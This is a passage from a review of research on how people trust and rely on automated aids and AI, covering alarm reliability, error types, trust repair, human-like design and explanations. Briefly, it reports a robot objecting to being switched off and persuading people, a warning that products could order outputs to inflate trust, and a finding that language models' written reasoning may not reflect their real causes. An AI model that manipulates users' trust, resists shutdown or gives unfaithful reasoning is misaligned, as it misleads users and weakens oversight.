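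Even that interval is probably too narrow. Rein and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly drawing random samples of the 34 comparisons as though they were independent, but many came from the same study. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and both came from one research group using similar simulated flying tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two, comparing the remaining studies gives no crossing point. A random sample of 12 studies, drawn with replacement from the original 12, would omit both about one time in nine.

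The effect of an imperfect aid also depends heavily on the task. When operators of a simulated drone were doing several tasks at once, an aid with 64% reliability made them worse at the one it was meant to help with (d between −0.42 and −0.78). In a laboratory study where searching was the only task, an aid with 67% reliability improved performance by about 3 standard deviations.

Participants could always see the raw information, so a bad aid could harm them only if it distracted them or if they followed it when they should not have. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* puts the threshold nearer 75% and notes that people may keep depending on a poor aid even when they would do better to ignore it. The threshold therefore depends partly on how people use aids, and training or a different display could change it, so 70% is a rough warning sign for a buyer.

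### Why most alerts can be false

Rein and colleagues wanted a threshold to judge Conflict Probe, a tool that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft may come too close. Controllers thought it gave too many false alerts. Its reliability was comfortably above the threshold if the analysts counted every pair of aircraft in their sample that had rightly produced no alert as a success. If they didn't count those pairs as successes, its reliability fell below even the lower end of their wide interval for the threshold.

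Correct silences dominate the count whenever a system looks for something rare, which is how the lung-clot software could be right about most scans and wrong in most of its alerts. With rarer dangers the gap widens. Suppose that an alarm detects 90% of dangerous events and sounds wrongly in 10% of safe cases, and that 2% of cases are dangerous. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm silent | Total |
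|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No danger | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The alarm is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a reliability of 90%. When it stays silent, it is right 99.8% of the time, but only 18 of its 116 alerts (about 16%) are true. An alarm that never sounded would be useless, yet it would be right in 98% of cases. A single reliability figure is therefore little help to a user deciding whether to believe the next alert.

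A person who ignores many of these alerts may be behaving sensibly. Acting on all of them catches 18 dangers but also leads to 98 needless responses. If the only choice is to act or not, acting is better when missing a danger is more than about 5.4 times as bad as responding needlessly (98 / 18). That is likely to be true of a blood clot in the lungs, and much less likely for a printer that needs servicing.

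Often the person can check before acting. Schuler sets out a rule for this case, which comes from work by Yang. Checking is better than ignoring an alert if

share of alerts that are true > cost of checking / (value of catching a danger + cost of missing one).

If the penalty for checking is half a unit and the other two quantities are one unit each, the threshold is 25%, so the person should ignore alerts that are true 16% of the time. If the penalty for missing a danger is ten units instead, the threshold drops to 4.5% and the person should check every alert.

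People respond to how often alerts are true. Schuler pooled 22 studies in which participants used an aid for one task while doing another. When the share of true alerts was ten percentage points higher, participants followed alerts without checking about seven points more often. The corresponding increase for silences was about nine points, which was not significantly different. Checking became less common as the aid improved, and following and checking were equally common when about 70% of alerts were true.

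Schuler notes that this is close to Wickens and Dixon's threshold and takes the match as a sign that people check when they should. However, the two figures measure different things. Wickens and Dixon's is the share of all outputs that are correct. In the example above, that share is 90%, while 16% of alerts are correct. The data on checking alerts also come from only three articles.

How people respond to alarms depends heavily on whether they can check them. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues that Schuler summarises, participants who could not verify alarms ignored many of them when most were false (the cry-wolf effect). Far fewer participants ignored alarms once they could check the underlying information, even when checking took more effort. They began ignoring alarms again when the experimenters made their other task more demanding.

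An aid can be useful even if it often gives false alerts. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the share of alerts that were true and how much an aid helped. In one of their studies, a laboratory search task, only 23% of alerts were true, yet the aid improved performance by more than one standard deviation. Participants in that study had nothing else to do, so a false alert did little harm.

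### False alarms and misses

Two equally reliable aids can make different errors, with one giving false alarms and the other missing real failures. If people respond to each kind of error separately, false alarms should reduce compliance with alerts, because alerts become less believable, and misses should make people less passive when the aid is silent, because silence no longer means all is well.

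Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, which left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right 60% of the time, and participants knew which kind of error to expect.

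The results matched much of the expected pattern. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid and 0.37 seconds for those whose aid missed failures. The false-alarm group accepted 93% of true alerts, apparently after checking them, and 35% of false ones. Students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge closely. They accepted the aid's silence only 5% of the time when it had missed a failure, but they also accepted it only 82% of the time when there was no failure, compared with 92% in the false-alarm group.

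In the false-alarm group, silence was always correct, so those students could have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded. Yet before any alert, they did unexpectedly worse at the joystick task than students with a perfect aid and, according to Dixon and colleagues, worse even than students with no aid. They seem to have kept looking at the gauge. False alarms reduced both compliance and passivity, while misses reduced only passivity. The false-alarm group also detected failures less accurately than the group with no aid.

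However, the false alarms were easier to notice than the misses. A false alarm is obvious as soon as the person looks at the gauge, but a miss may go unnoticed until the trial ends. The false-alarm group also heard 72 alerts and the misses group only 8, so some of the damage may have come from frequent interruptions. With about eight students in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences.

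Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, addressed the first of these problems by making false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored drones using an aid that warned of collisions. The imperfect aids were 70% reliable, according to Yamani's slides on the same experiment, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025). Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts, and trust grew during the experiment only when the aid was perfect. However, compliance was higher with the aid that missed collisions, and passivity was higher with the aid that gave false alarms.

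So people may trust two aids equally but use them differently, because a general rating of trust does not distinguish between an aid's alerts and its silences. This fits the idea that people respond to each kind of error separately, but it does not rule out some spillover. Because the comparison is between two flawed aids, false alarms could also reduce passivity, but less than misses do. Yamani also concedes that an error rate of about 30% is unrealistically high.

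It is less clear which error people react to more strongly. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which compliance fell by roughly 25% when the share of alerts that were correct dropped from 90% to 70%. Passivity fell as much when the share of silences that were correct dropped only from 98% to 93%. Gérard and Manzey concluded that people are more sensitive to misses. But the share of alerts that were wrong had tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of silences that were wrong had risen 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7%. If people respond to the relative increase in wrong signals, they reacted about equally to both errors.

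### What one error costs

A single failure often seems to lower trust or use more than a single success raises it. In another maritime experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues, which Schuler also summarises, the aid's reliability varied between 55% and 95%. Participants who started with the poor version increased their use slowly when it improved, while those who started with the good version reduced their use by more when it got worse. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's errors affected people more strongly than its correct advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people use an algorithm less after seeing it err.

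Some of this asymmetry is justified when the aid is good, though researchers sometimes treat it as a bias. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that an aid is right 90% of the time or 70% of the time. A success is 1.29 times as likely from the better aid (0.9 / 0.7), while a failure is three times as likely from the worse one (0.3 / 0.1). It therefore takes five successes to offset one failure. The asymmetry should nearly vanish with poor aids, because a success and a failure are almost equally informative to a user deciding whether an aid is right 60% or 50% of the time. To show that people overreact to failures, an experiment would have to compare their responses with a calculation of this kind.

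Correcting errors may also do little to increase trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some conditions had help from an AI. Trust in the adviser fell when the adviser overlooked an invalid course, even though the final schedule was always correct. The AI that caught the mistake gained no corresponding trust. Because the adviser made the errors, the experiment does not show how people react when an AI fails. It does suggest that people may notice who made an error more than who fixed it.

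The timing of an error may also matter. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had labelled as dangerous or safe. Participants played either a military operator or a social media moderator. Most saw one false alarm, which was either serious or minor and came at the start, at the end or at a random point. Average trust on a five-point scale was lowest, at 2.72, after a serious error on the last image, compared with 3.35 after a minor error on the last image.

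The effect was clear only in the military role. When Freel and colleagues left out participants who had seen no errors, the evidence that timing and severity interacted weakened (p = 0.08). They also measured trust immediately after the last image, so people who saw an early error had since watched the AI get up to 13 images right, while those who saw a late error had no such chance to recover their trust. Measuring trust the next day might have shown a smaller difference. In a study of companion robots that Freel and colleagues cite, by contrast, serious early errors did more damage than late ones.

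They warn, based on their results, that a company could arrange its product's outputs so that a session ends well, which would raise users' trust without making the product any better.

Errors on easy items are also likely to reduce trust and use because the user can see them. A radiologist will notice when software misses an obvious clot, but may never learn of one they both missed. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* lists the obviousness of errors among the things that can alter how much people depend on an aid. When a system fails at something simple, users may also infer that it must be worse at hard things. One of Freel and colleagues' participants refused to trust the AI because "a human would not have made that mistake".

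This inference is reasonable for people, whose skill at easy tasks usually goes with skill at hard ones, but it is less safe for machines. Software may fail on a scan that any radiologist could read and still detect clots that most radiologists would miss. A user who judges it only by its visible errors could trust it too little in the cases where it would help.

### Repairing trust after an error

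Designers have tried to restore trust by having machines apologise, deny the fault, explain what happened or promise to do better. In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues (2024) report that some studies of these methods found positive effects, others found none and a few found negative ones. They consider apologies the most consistently effective method and say that adding an explanation can make an apology more effective. The results may differ partly because of the timing of the repair and the type and severity of the error.

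Their own experiment shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of an apology. Eighty people worked with a software agent called RescueBot to find and carry victims in a simulated flood. The agent forecast the rain three times, each time advising them to shelter or carry on. Its second forecast was wrong, and anyone who followed it could lose ten points. RescueBot then explained that it had mistaken heavy rain for light rain and apologized. Its third forecast was correct.

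Trust returned to its original level in the two groups that worked separately from the agent, whether on the same jobs or different ones. It did not fully return in the two groups that could or had to do jobs together with it. Every group received the same apology and then the same correct forecast, so either could have produced the recovery. Separating their effects would require a group that saw the same error and later performance but received no apology.

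The methods also differ in how much they help the user judge whether the error will happen again. An apology doesn't help with this. An explanation may help if it tells the user which conditions cause errors, and a promise is useful only if the developers have fixed the fault. If the machine's reliability has not changed and the user's trust was about right after the error, an apology that raises trust makes calibration worse.

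Full recovery of trust may not be a good measure of success. In Verhagen and colleagues' experiment, the groups that worked jointly with the agent did not fully regain their trust in it, but their trust matched its actual trustworthiness more closely than other groups' trust did.

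## Human-like looks and behaviour

Designers give machines human-like features such as faces, voices, names and a conversational manner. RescueBot's apology for its bad forecast is another example. Researchers use the word anthropomorphism both for such features and for a user's impression that a machine is human-like. Designers control the features but not the impression, which may depend on how much the user already trusts the machine.

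### How manner could raise trust

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) starts from Computers Are Social Actors, a line of research that began in the early 1990s. Its experiments found that people are polite to computers and apply gender stereotypes to them. In one experiment, participants rated a television labelled a specialist, which showed only news or only entertainment, as more informative than one labelled a generalist, which showed both. Reeves and Nass, who developed this work, argued that the human brain has not evolved to tell simulated social partners from real ones.

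Someone who talks fluently about blood clots probably knows something about them, but a software company can add a fluent voice without improving the software's detection of clots. Suppose the lung-clot software is given a name and a calm voice but still raises 88 correct alerts and 126 false ones per 1,000 scans. If its new manner leads radiologists to accept an extra 10% of all alerts, they will accept about 9 more correct ones and 13 more false ones. The voice is equally calm for correct and false alerts, so it can't help radiologists tell them apart. If they trusted the software too little before, the voice might by chance bring their overall trust closer to the level its accuracy warrants.

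In an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues include in their analysis, 81 participants interacted with Pepper, a humanoid robot that either made errors or did not, and either spoke warmly or did not. Trust had a correlation of about 0.33 (d = 0.7) with the absence of errors and about 0.15 (d = 0.3) with warm language. Warm language therefore made up for a little under half of the trust lost to errors. With so few participants, though, the true effect of warmth could be zero.

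### Single cues

A social cue is a feature, such as a gesture, a smile or a tone of voice, that people use to learn about others. Xu and colleagues searched four databases up to May 2020 for experiments that varied at least one such cue in a "social robot", a term they use broadly to include chatbots and voice assistants. They found 44 results on trust, from 4,147 participants. For each, they compared the more human-like or natural version with the more machine-like one.

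| Cue | Example of a comparison | Results | Average correlation with trust, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Smooth or jerky motion | 8 | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Language | Human-like or plain wording | 7 | 0.22 |
| Face | With or without eye gaze | 6 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Voice | Human or synthetic | 8 | 0.13 |
| Appearance | Human-like or machine-like body | 13 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| All cues, including touch | | 44 | 0.14 to 0.17 |

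The estimates are ranges because the original papers described nine of the results only as "not significant". Counting these as zero gives the lower figure, and leaving them out gives the higher one. The lower figure is safer because the higher one excludes only results that were not significant.

The overall correlation (a d of about 0.3) is almost the same as the 0.15 for AI performance in the experiments Yu pooled. Both figures depend on what the experimenters chose to vary, so manner and performance may not matter equally. Still, in typical experiments, changing a machine's manner has shifted people's stated trust about as much as changing how well it works, although only better performance gives people a good reason to trust it more.

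The ranking of cues is much less secure. Xu and colleagues conclude that language, movement and faces tend to matter more than voice and appearance. Their test ignores differences between studies by treating all the participants in a category as if they came from one large study. It is also one-sided, so smaller differences count as significant than in the usual two-sided test. In the two-sided test, with unreported results counted as zero, only language and appearance differ significantly. Even that result depends on including the comparison between the error-free and the erring Pepper in the language category, which is questionable because the difference is one of performance. Without that comparison, the average for language falls to about 0.20 and the difference from appearance is no longer significant.

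The voice category includes studies that made different comparisons and got very different results. The largest, with 640 people, compared a human voice with a synthetic one and found a correlation of only 0.07. Another, with 110 people, compared a smiling voice with a neutral one and found 0.39. A voice's tone may matter more than whether it sounds human. Synthetic voices have also improved since these experiments and now sound more like human ones.

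Cues also need to match. In a study that Xu and colleagues describe, people disclosed less of their private information to a computer agent when it had a human-like face and a machine voice, or a machine-like face and a human voice. They reported more trust when the face and voice matched, even if both were machine-like.

### Trusting a robot with a secret

Because a machine may seem kind without seeming competent, *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) separates social trust, a belief that the robot will keep its word, from competency trust, a belief that it is capable or reliable. Researchers may measure social trust by whether a child tells the robot a secret, and competency trust by whether the child follows its instructions or accepts the name it gives an unfamiliar object.

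The meta-analysis by Stower and colleagues covers 20 studies of children aged 3 to 17 and compares more human-like conditions with more robot-like ones. Human-likeness had no significant effect on social trust (d = 0.18, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.38). The effect on competency trust depended on the statistical model. It was 0.17 and not significant when they analysed competency trust alone, but −0.26 and significant when they analysed it together with social trust. They take this as tentative evidence that children see human-like robots as less competent.

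The change of sign probably comes from one odd result. Stower and colleagues counted robots that made errors as the more human-like condition, because earlier work had found that people see erring robots as more human. In the first model, errors appear to raise children's trust in a robot's competence by 1.80 standard deviations. In the second model that figure is 0.20, while the averages for the other kinds of comparison stay the same. The combined analysis also seems to contain 25 results, although the two separate analyses contain 12 and 14, a total of 26. Only two studies supplied results on errors and competency trust. According to the meta-analysis's summary, one found no consistent difference, and the other found that a robot lost credibility when its hint was wrong. Neither finding fits an increase of 1.80, so someone may have entered a result with the wrong sign.

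Without that result, the very limited evidence on competence leans slightly against human-likeness. The only significant comparison in the combined model concerns the robot's behaviour, and it rests on three results from a single study. The average study had only about an 11% chance of detecting effects this small, whereas researchers usually aim for 80%. In half of the 14 results on social trust, the "more human-like" option was an actual human. Such comparisons matter even more for liking, where the meta-analysis found a clear negative effect of human-likeness (−0.54). This is partly because children liked robots better than they liked adult interviewers, which doesn't show how a robot should look.

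### Features and impressions

Yu found a link between anthropomorphism and trust in AI of ρ = 0.32, or 0.28 without one outlying study. This is stronger than the link found in experiments on single cues. The 80% credibility interval runs from 0.00 to 0.64, so human-likeness may go with much higher trust in some settings and make no difference in others.

However, Yu defines anthropomorphism as a perception that the AI has human qualities such as feelings, and trust may itself create that perception. For example, a person who has found a chatbot helpful for months may describe it as understanding because it has been helpful. In that case, making the chatbot seem more human would raise trust less than the correlation suggests.

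The same data give some support for this suspicion. Interaction quality, a related factor that includes how responsive and immediate the AI is, correlated with trust at 0.42 in correlational studies but at only 0.09 in experiments. People who trust an AI evidently tend to describe their interactions with it favourably, but deliberately changing the interaction has done little to raise trust.

Apart from Yu's correction for measurement error, the gap between 0.32 and the 0.14 to 0.17 for manipulated cues could also arise because a cue only partly determines how human an assistant seems. If adding a human voice correlates at 0.5 with how human an assistant seems, and that impression affects trust with a strength of 0.32, the voice will correlate with trust at 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. The pooled figures are therefore consistent both with impressions causing trust and with impressions partly resulting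 from it. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by making one chatbot more accurate than another, keeping their manner identical, and asking people which seems more human.

In a doctoral thesis that combines three experiments with a meta-analysis, Zaichen Li found that visual features make a machine look more human, while verbal features make it seem to have a more human-like mind. Users' beliefs about that mind probably matter for trust. In Yu's data, trust correlated at 0.70 with the AI's perceived ability, 0.27 with its perceived benevolence and 0.20 with its perceived integrity. These are again users' own ratings, but they suggest that a chatbot gains more trust by sounding knowledgeable than by sounding kind. Sounding knowledgeable is also more dangerous than sounding kind when the chatbot's answer is wrong.

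### The uncanny valley

Some companies choose human-like service robots to encourage customers to use them, while others choose machine-like ones to avoid the uncanny valley, according to *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021). The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley in 1970. He thought that people would like robots more as they became more human-like, until the robots looked almost but not quite human and seemed eerie. Affinity would recover only as a robot became indistinguishable from a person. The name refers to the dip this would make in a graph of affinity against human likeness.

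*A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley’s Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) pooled 247 effects from 72 studies and found a large average effect (g = 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22). Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. Leaving out the least precise quarter or so of the effects lowered the average to 0.68.

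Even the lower figure is about twice the size of the positive effect of social cues on trust. Both results can hold, mainly because they concern different stretches of Mori's curve. Many of the robots in trust experiments, such as Pepper and the small humanoid NAO, are plainly machines. Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, examined 131 evaluations of real robots, shown in person or in pictures and videos, by 3,556 people who had all answered the same questionnaire. Robots that people rated as more human-like were also more likeable, at low to medium levels of human-likeness. So few of the robots were highly human-like that Mara and colleagues could not test whether liking then falls. (Both scores are again users' ratings, so liking a robot may have made it seem more human.)

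Xu and colleagues' method could also have hidden an uncanny valley. When a study tested several levels of human-likeness, they compared only the most human-like version with the most machine-like one, so they would have missed an eerie version in between.

Uncanny-valley studies are designed to produce the effect. Many use stimuli that would not appear in a commercial product, such as faces with distorted proportions, which gave the largest average effect (1.46). Another 26 studies met the other criteria but did not report enough data to calculate an effect, mostly when it was not significant, so the overall average may still be too high.

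The average also mixes two comparisons. The drop from a likeable but clearly artificial figure to a nearly human one was 0.64, while the rise from the nearly human one to a real or fully convincing human was 1.34. The first number is the relevant one for a designer deciding whether to replace a friendly machine with an android.

Eeriness and distrust are also different reactions. A traveller could find an android receptionist creepy and still believe what it says about train times. Similarly, Diel and colleagues note that viewers may find the train conductor in the animated film *The Polar Express* both warm and uncanny. Most of the effects they analysed come from ratings such as "eerie" or "likable" given to images and videos.

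Text chatbots have no face, so this evidence has little direct bearing on them. But an impression of a human-like mind can also unsettle people. Gray and Wegner, whose work Diel and colleagues discuss but did not include in their pooled analysis, found that machines seemed uncanny when people perceived them as conscious. Some of their material was only a written description of a supercomputer. A chatbot that claims to have feelings might therefore make some users uneasy, even if fluency alone would not.

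### What people do

People can like a machine, or say they trust it, without acting on its advice. Xu and colleagues excluded five articles for measuring trust through behaviour, such as how people divided resources, so their averages reflect only the trust people reported. In the uncanny-valley data, the combined measures of trust showed a significant effect, but the amount of money people entrusted to a robot in an investment game did not.

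Human-like behaviour can influence people. In one experiment that Xu and colleagues describe, participants were more likely to leave the NAO robot switched on after it objected to being switched off. In another, a robot with eye gaze was better at prompting people to donate money than one without. But a request or a plea has no right answer, so these results don't show whether people would also follow a human-like machine's bad advice. Testing this would require an experiment in which a plain assistant and a human-like one give identical recommendations, some of them wrong, and researchers record each person's answer before and after the advice.

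A human-like manner might affect reliance without changing trust. Hinds and colleagues found that people felt less responsible for a task when they shared it with a human-like robot than with a machine-like one. If the same is true of decision aids, a radiologist working with a human-like assistant might check fewer scans because she feels less responsible for the work.

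## Explanations, transparency and stated confidence

Designers can also try to improve reliance by giving users more information about a system. They could publish how the lung-clot software works, including the scans they trained it on and the kinds of image it handles badly. They could show why it gave a particular answer, as the heat map over one vessel partly does, or how sure it is, perhaps by printing "70%" beside an alert. Researchers often use "transparency" or "explainability" for both general descriptions and the reasons behind single answers. Some also count stated confidence as an explanation, so pooled results tend to mix all three.

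### What the information would have to do

To improve reliance, the information has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Its user accepts 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. That makes 72 correct decisions (64 right answers accepted and 8 wrong ones rejected). If an explanation makes every answer more convincing and raises both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, the total rises to 78. But the user now rejects only 6 wrong answers instead of 8, and would make 80 correct decisions by accepting everything. If the program gets only 40 questions right, the same explanation lowers the total from 56 to 54.

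An explanation that raised acceptance of right answers by ten percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten would add ten correct decisions per hundred answers of either kind. A general description of the system could do this if it identified the cases the system handles badly and users recognised those cases when they met them. To have the same effect, the reasons given for an answer would have to look worse when the answer was wrong, and stated confidence would have to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A program that is right 80% of the time could truthfully attach "80% sure" to every answer, but users could not tell from that which answers to reject.

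### Explanations and trust

Explainability is associated with somewhat higher trust in AI. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between the two (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Their I², the percentage of variation between results not due to chance, was 78%. They estimated the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which implies that 80% of them fall between about 0.07 and 0.32 (the 80% credibility interval). They call the relationship moderate in their abstract and weak in their main text. "Weak" fits better because moderate correlations start at 0.3 on the scale they use.

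This average is hard to interpret. Atf and Lewis meant to exclude studies that lacked the necessary statistics, yet they say 30 of the 90 measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews. Another 17 focused on data governance and ethics, which may have little to do with explaining an AI's answers.

Yu found a slightly stronger link between trust and transparency, meaning how apparent an AI's rules and logic are to the user (ρ = 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.31). The average was 0.25 in experiments and 0.47 in correlational studies, where people who trust an AI may also feel that they understand it. The experimental figure, equivalent to a d of about 0.5, is higher than the 0.15 for performance. So in typical experiments, revealing more about how an AI works has raised trust at least as much as making it work better.

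Some users care little about such details. Atf and Lewis describe a project by Cech and Wagner in Vienna, in which residents helped create a digital platform that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculations did little to increase their trust, which came largely from believing that researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had built the tool. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was based more on purpose than on process.

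### Whether explanations make decisions more accurate

Two meta-analyses examine whether explanations improve decisions as well as trust. They are *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). Both pool experiments on classification tasks, such as judging whether a hotel review is fake, and report standardised mean differences in accuracy between separate groups of people.

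| | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 9 | 27 |
| AI advice with explanations, compared with no help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI advice with explanations, compared with AI advice alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Most of the benefit over working without help evidently comes from the advice itself. In the experiments where Schemmer and colleagues could compare advice with and without explanations, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was mostly between 5 and 12 percentage points. A gain of 0.09 standard deviations would therefore mean at most about one extra correct decision in 100.

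Even that gain is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, considering factors such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they dropped any from the analysis. The average gain was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall gain to 0.07, with a confidence interval that just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15). The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average gain was 0.11 for explanations that show which features of a case influenced the answer, 0.07 for those that show similar cases and −0.02 for those that show what would have changed the answer.

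A small average effect can combine explanations that help with others that do harm. The 11 comparisons behind Schemmer and colleagues' average of 0.07 range from −0.55 to 1.36. The highest comes from a study of insulin doses with only about 15 people in each group. The lowest comes from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They were right 60% of the time when they saw the AI's prediction with a rule explaining it, and 64% with the prediction alone. Across this task and another about income, AI predictions generally improved accuracy, but explanations had no significant effect.

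Explanations are not necessarily more useful to experts. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), explanations did not improve on AI advice alone in a dataset of decisions by expert dermatologists. More fluent text does not necessarily help either. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that analyses written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or reliance, whether people saw them all at once or one after another.

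### Why people accept explained mistakes

An AI can usually produce an explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and the explanation may make both more convincing. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, which Schemmer and colleagues summarise, people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from law school admission tests. Explanations tended to make them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. In van der Waa and colleagues' insulin study, people also followed the advice more often when it came with an explanation. But explanations did not change how often people followed correct or incorrect predictions about reoffending and income.

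Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, suggest several reasons. The mere presence of an explanation can raise trust, even if the explanation is poor. People who see an explanation before they have formed a view may anchor on it. If the AI's reasons match their intuitions, they may take this as confirmation, and if not, they may explain the difference away. For example, a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative might highlight the words that influenced it most. If it highlights "great" in "a great way to ruin an evening", the highlight accurately shows why the program wrongly called the review positive, but a hurried reader may notice the cheerful word and agree.

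In another experiment that Schemmer and colleagues summarise, Carton and colleagues asked people to identify toxic online comments. Highlighting the suspect passages tended to make people miss more toxic comments but wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, perhaps because they paid less attention to the rest of the text.

Users' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations work. When Buçinca and colleagues had people judge the fat content of meals from photographs, explanations that gave examples made it easier to spot the AI's errors. But participants preferred explanations that gave rules, and trusted them more.

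### When checking costs less than solving

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI reports that the maze has a way out and highlights the path, the user can check in seconds whether the path runs through a wall. Without the path, the user would have to trust the AI blindly or solve the maze alone.

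Fok and Weld classified 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, and five cases is a small sample.

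Experiments give the idea better support. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 people in total solved mazes with a simulated AI. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the possible gain, much as users of alarms do. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 pence and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting every answer earns 8 pence on average for no effort. Checking earns 10 pence if it catches and corrects every error, so it is worthwhile only if the extra 2 pence outweighs the effort. With a reward of 50 pence, the extra gain rises to 10 pence. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the extra gain, but not if using it takes as much effort as doing the task.

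The results fit this account. When the mazes were easy, people accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without explanations. When the mazes were harder, explanations reduced over-reliance, especially if they were easy to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit partly because checking took too much effort. In one of those experiments, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its answer by listing the calories of each ingredient. To check the list, people had to estimate each figure and add them up, which is about as hard as estimating the total.

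There is no such shortcut for many important decisions. A list of the factors behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend cannot show whether he will. The heat map on a lung scan is more useful, because the radiologist can check the marked vessel for a clot. But it helps only with alerts, since a clot that the software misses leaves no marked vessel to check. Similarly, a highlighted path can prove only that a maze has an exit, not that it has none.

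On this view, an explanation can be useful for a single decision even if it doesn't describe the AI's actual reasoning. Atf and Lewis cite work by Turpin showing that the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes out may not reflect what caused its answer. A user can still check those steps for mistakes, but the steps may be a poor guide to how the model will handle the next question.

### Evidence in place of argument

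Showing the evidence behind answers also makes them easier to check. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims that a language model had judged true or false. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Each verdict came with the model's certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents, which participants could open on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and a third read neither. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

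Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and explanations made no significant difference to these rates. But explanations did reduce checking. Without them, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw explanations. Asked what they had based each decision on, participants named the evidence 68% of the time, the explanation 52% and the verdict itself 41%.

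People who trusted the system more said they used its explanations more often (r = 0.26) and the evidence less often (r = −0.29). One participant wrote that they had to check the AI's claims because they didn't trust it. If that is typical, people who trust the system more may be both the most likely to need the evidence and the least likely to read it.

The study does not establish how trust related to use of the verdicts. The correlation was 0.43 across all participants, but −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 within the three groups. It can reverse like this only if the groups differ greatly in both trust and use, and Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in either. Some of these figures are therefore probably wrong. Reversed signs alone would not fully explain the conflict, because the three correlations would then average only about 0.29.

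The high rate of checking may also depend on the design. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to see the evidence, only 10% to 28% did so.

### Reasons that match the user's own

People may also choose an adviser because its reasons appeal to them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied this with eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. They used a questionnaire about values to infer which option each of their 121 participants would favour. Someone who ranked kindness above achievement, for example, would supposedly choose the party. That person then saw advice from three chatbots:

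- one recommended the party because being there shows care for the friend;
- one recommended the party because attending would strengthen the person's reputation;
- one recommended staying home, because caring for a friend over the long term also means not overextending oneself.

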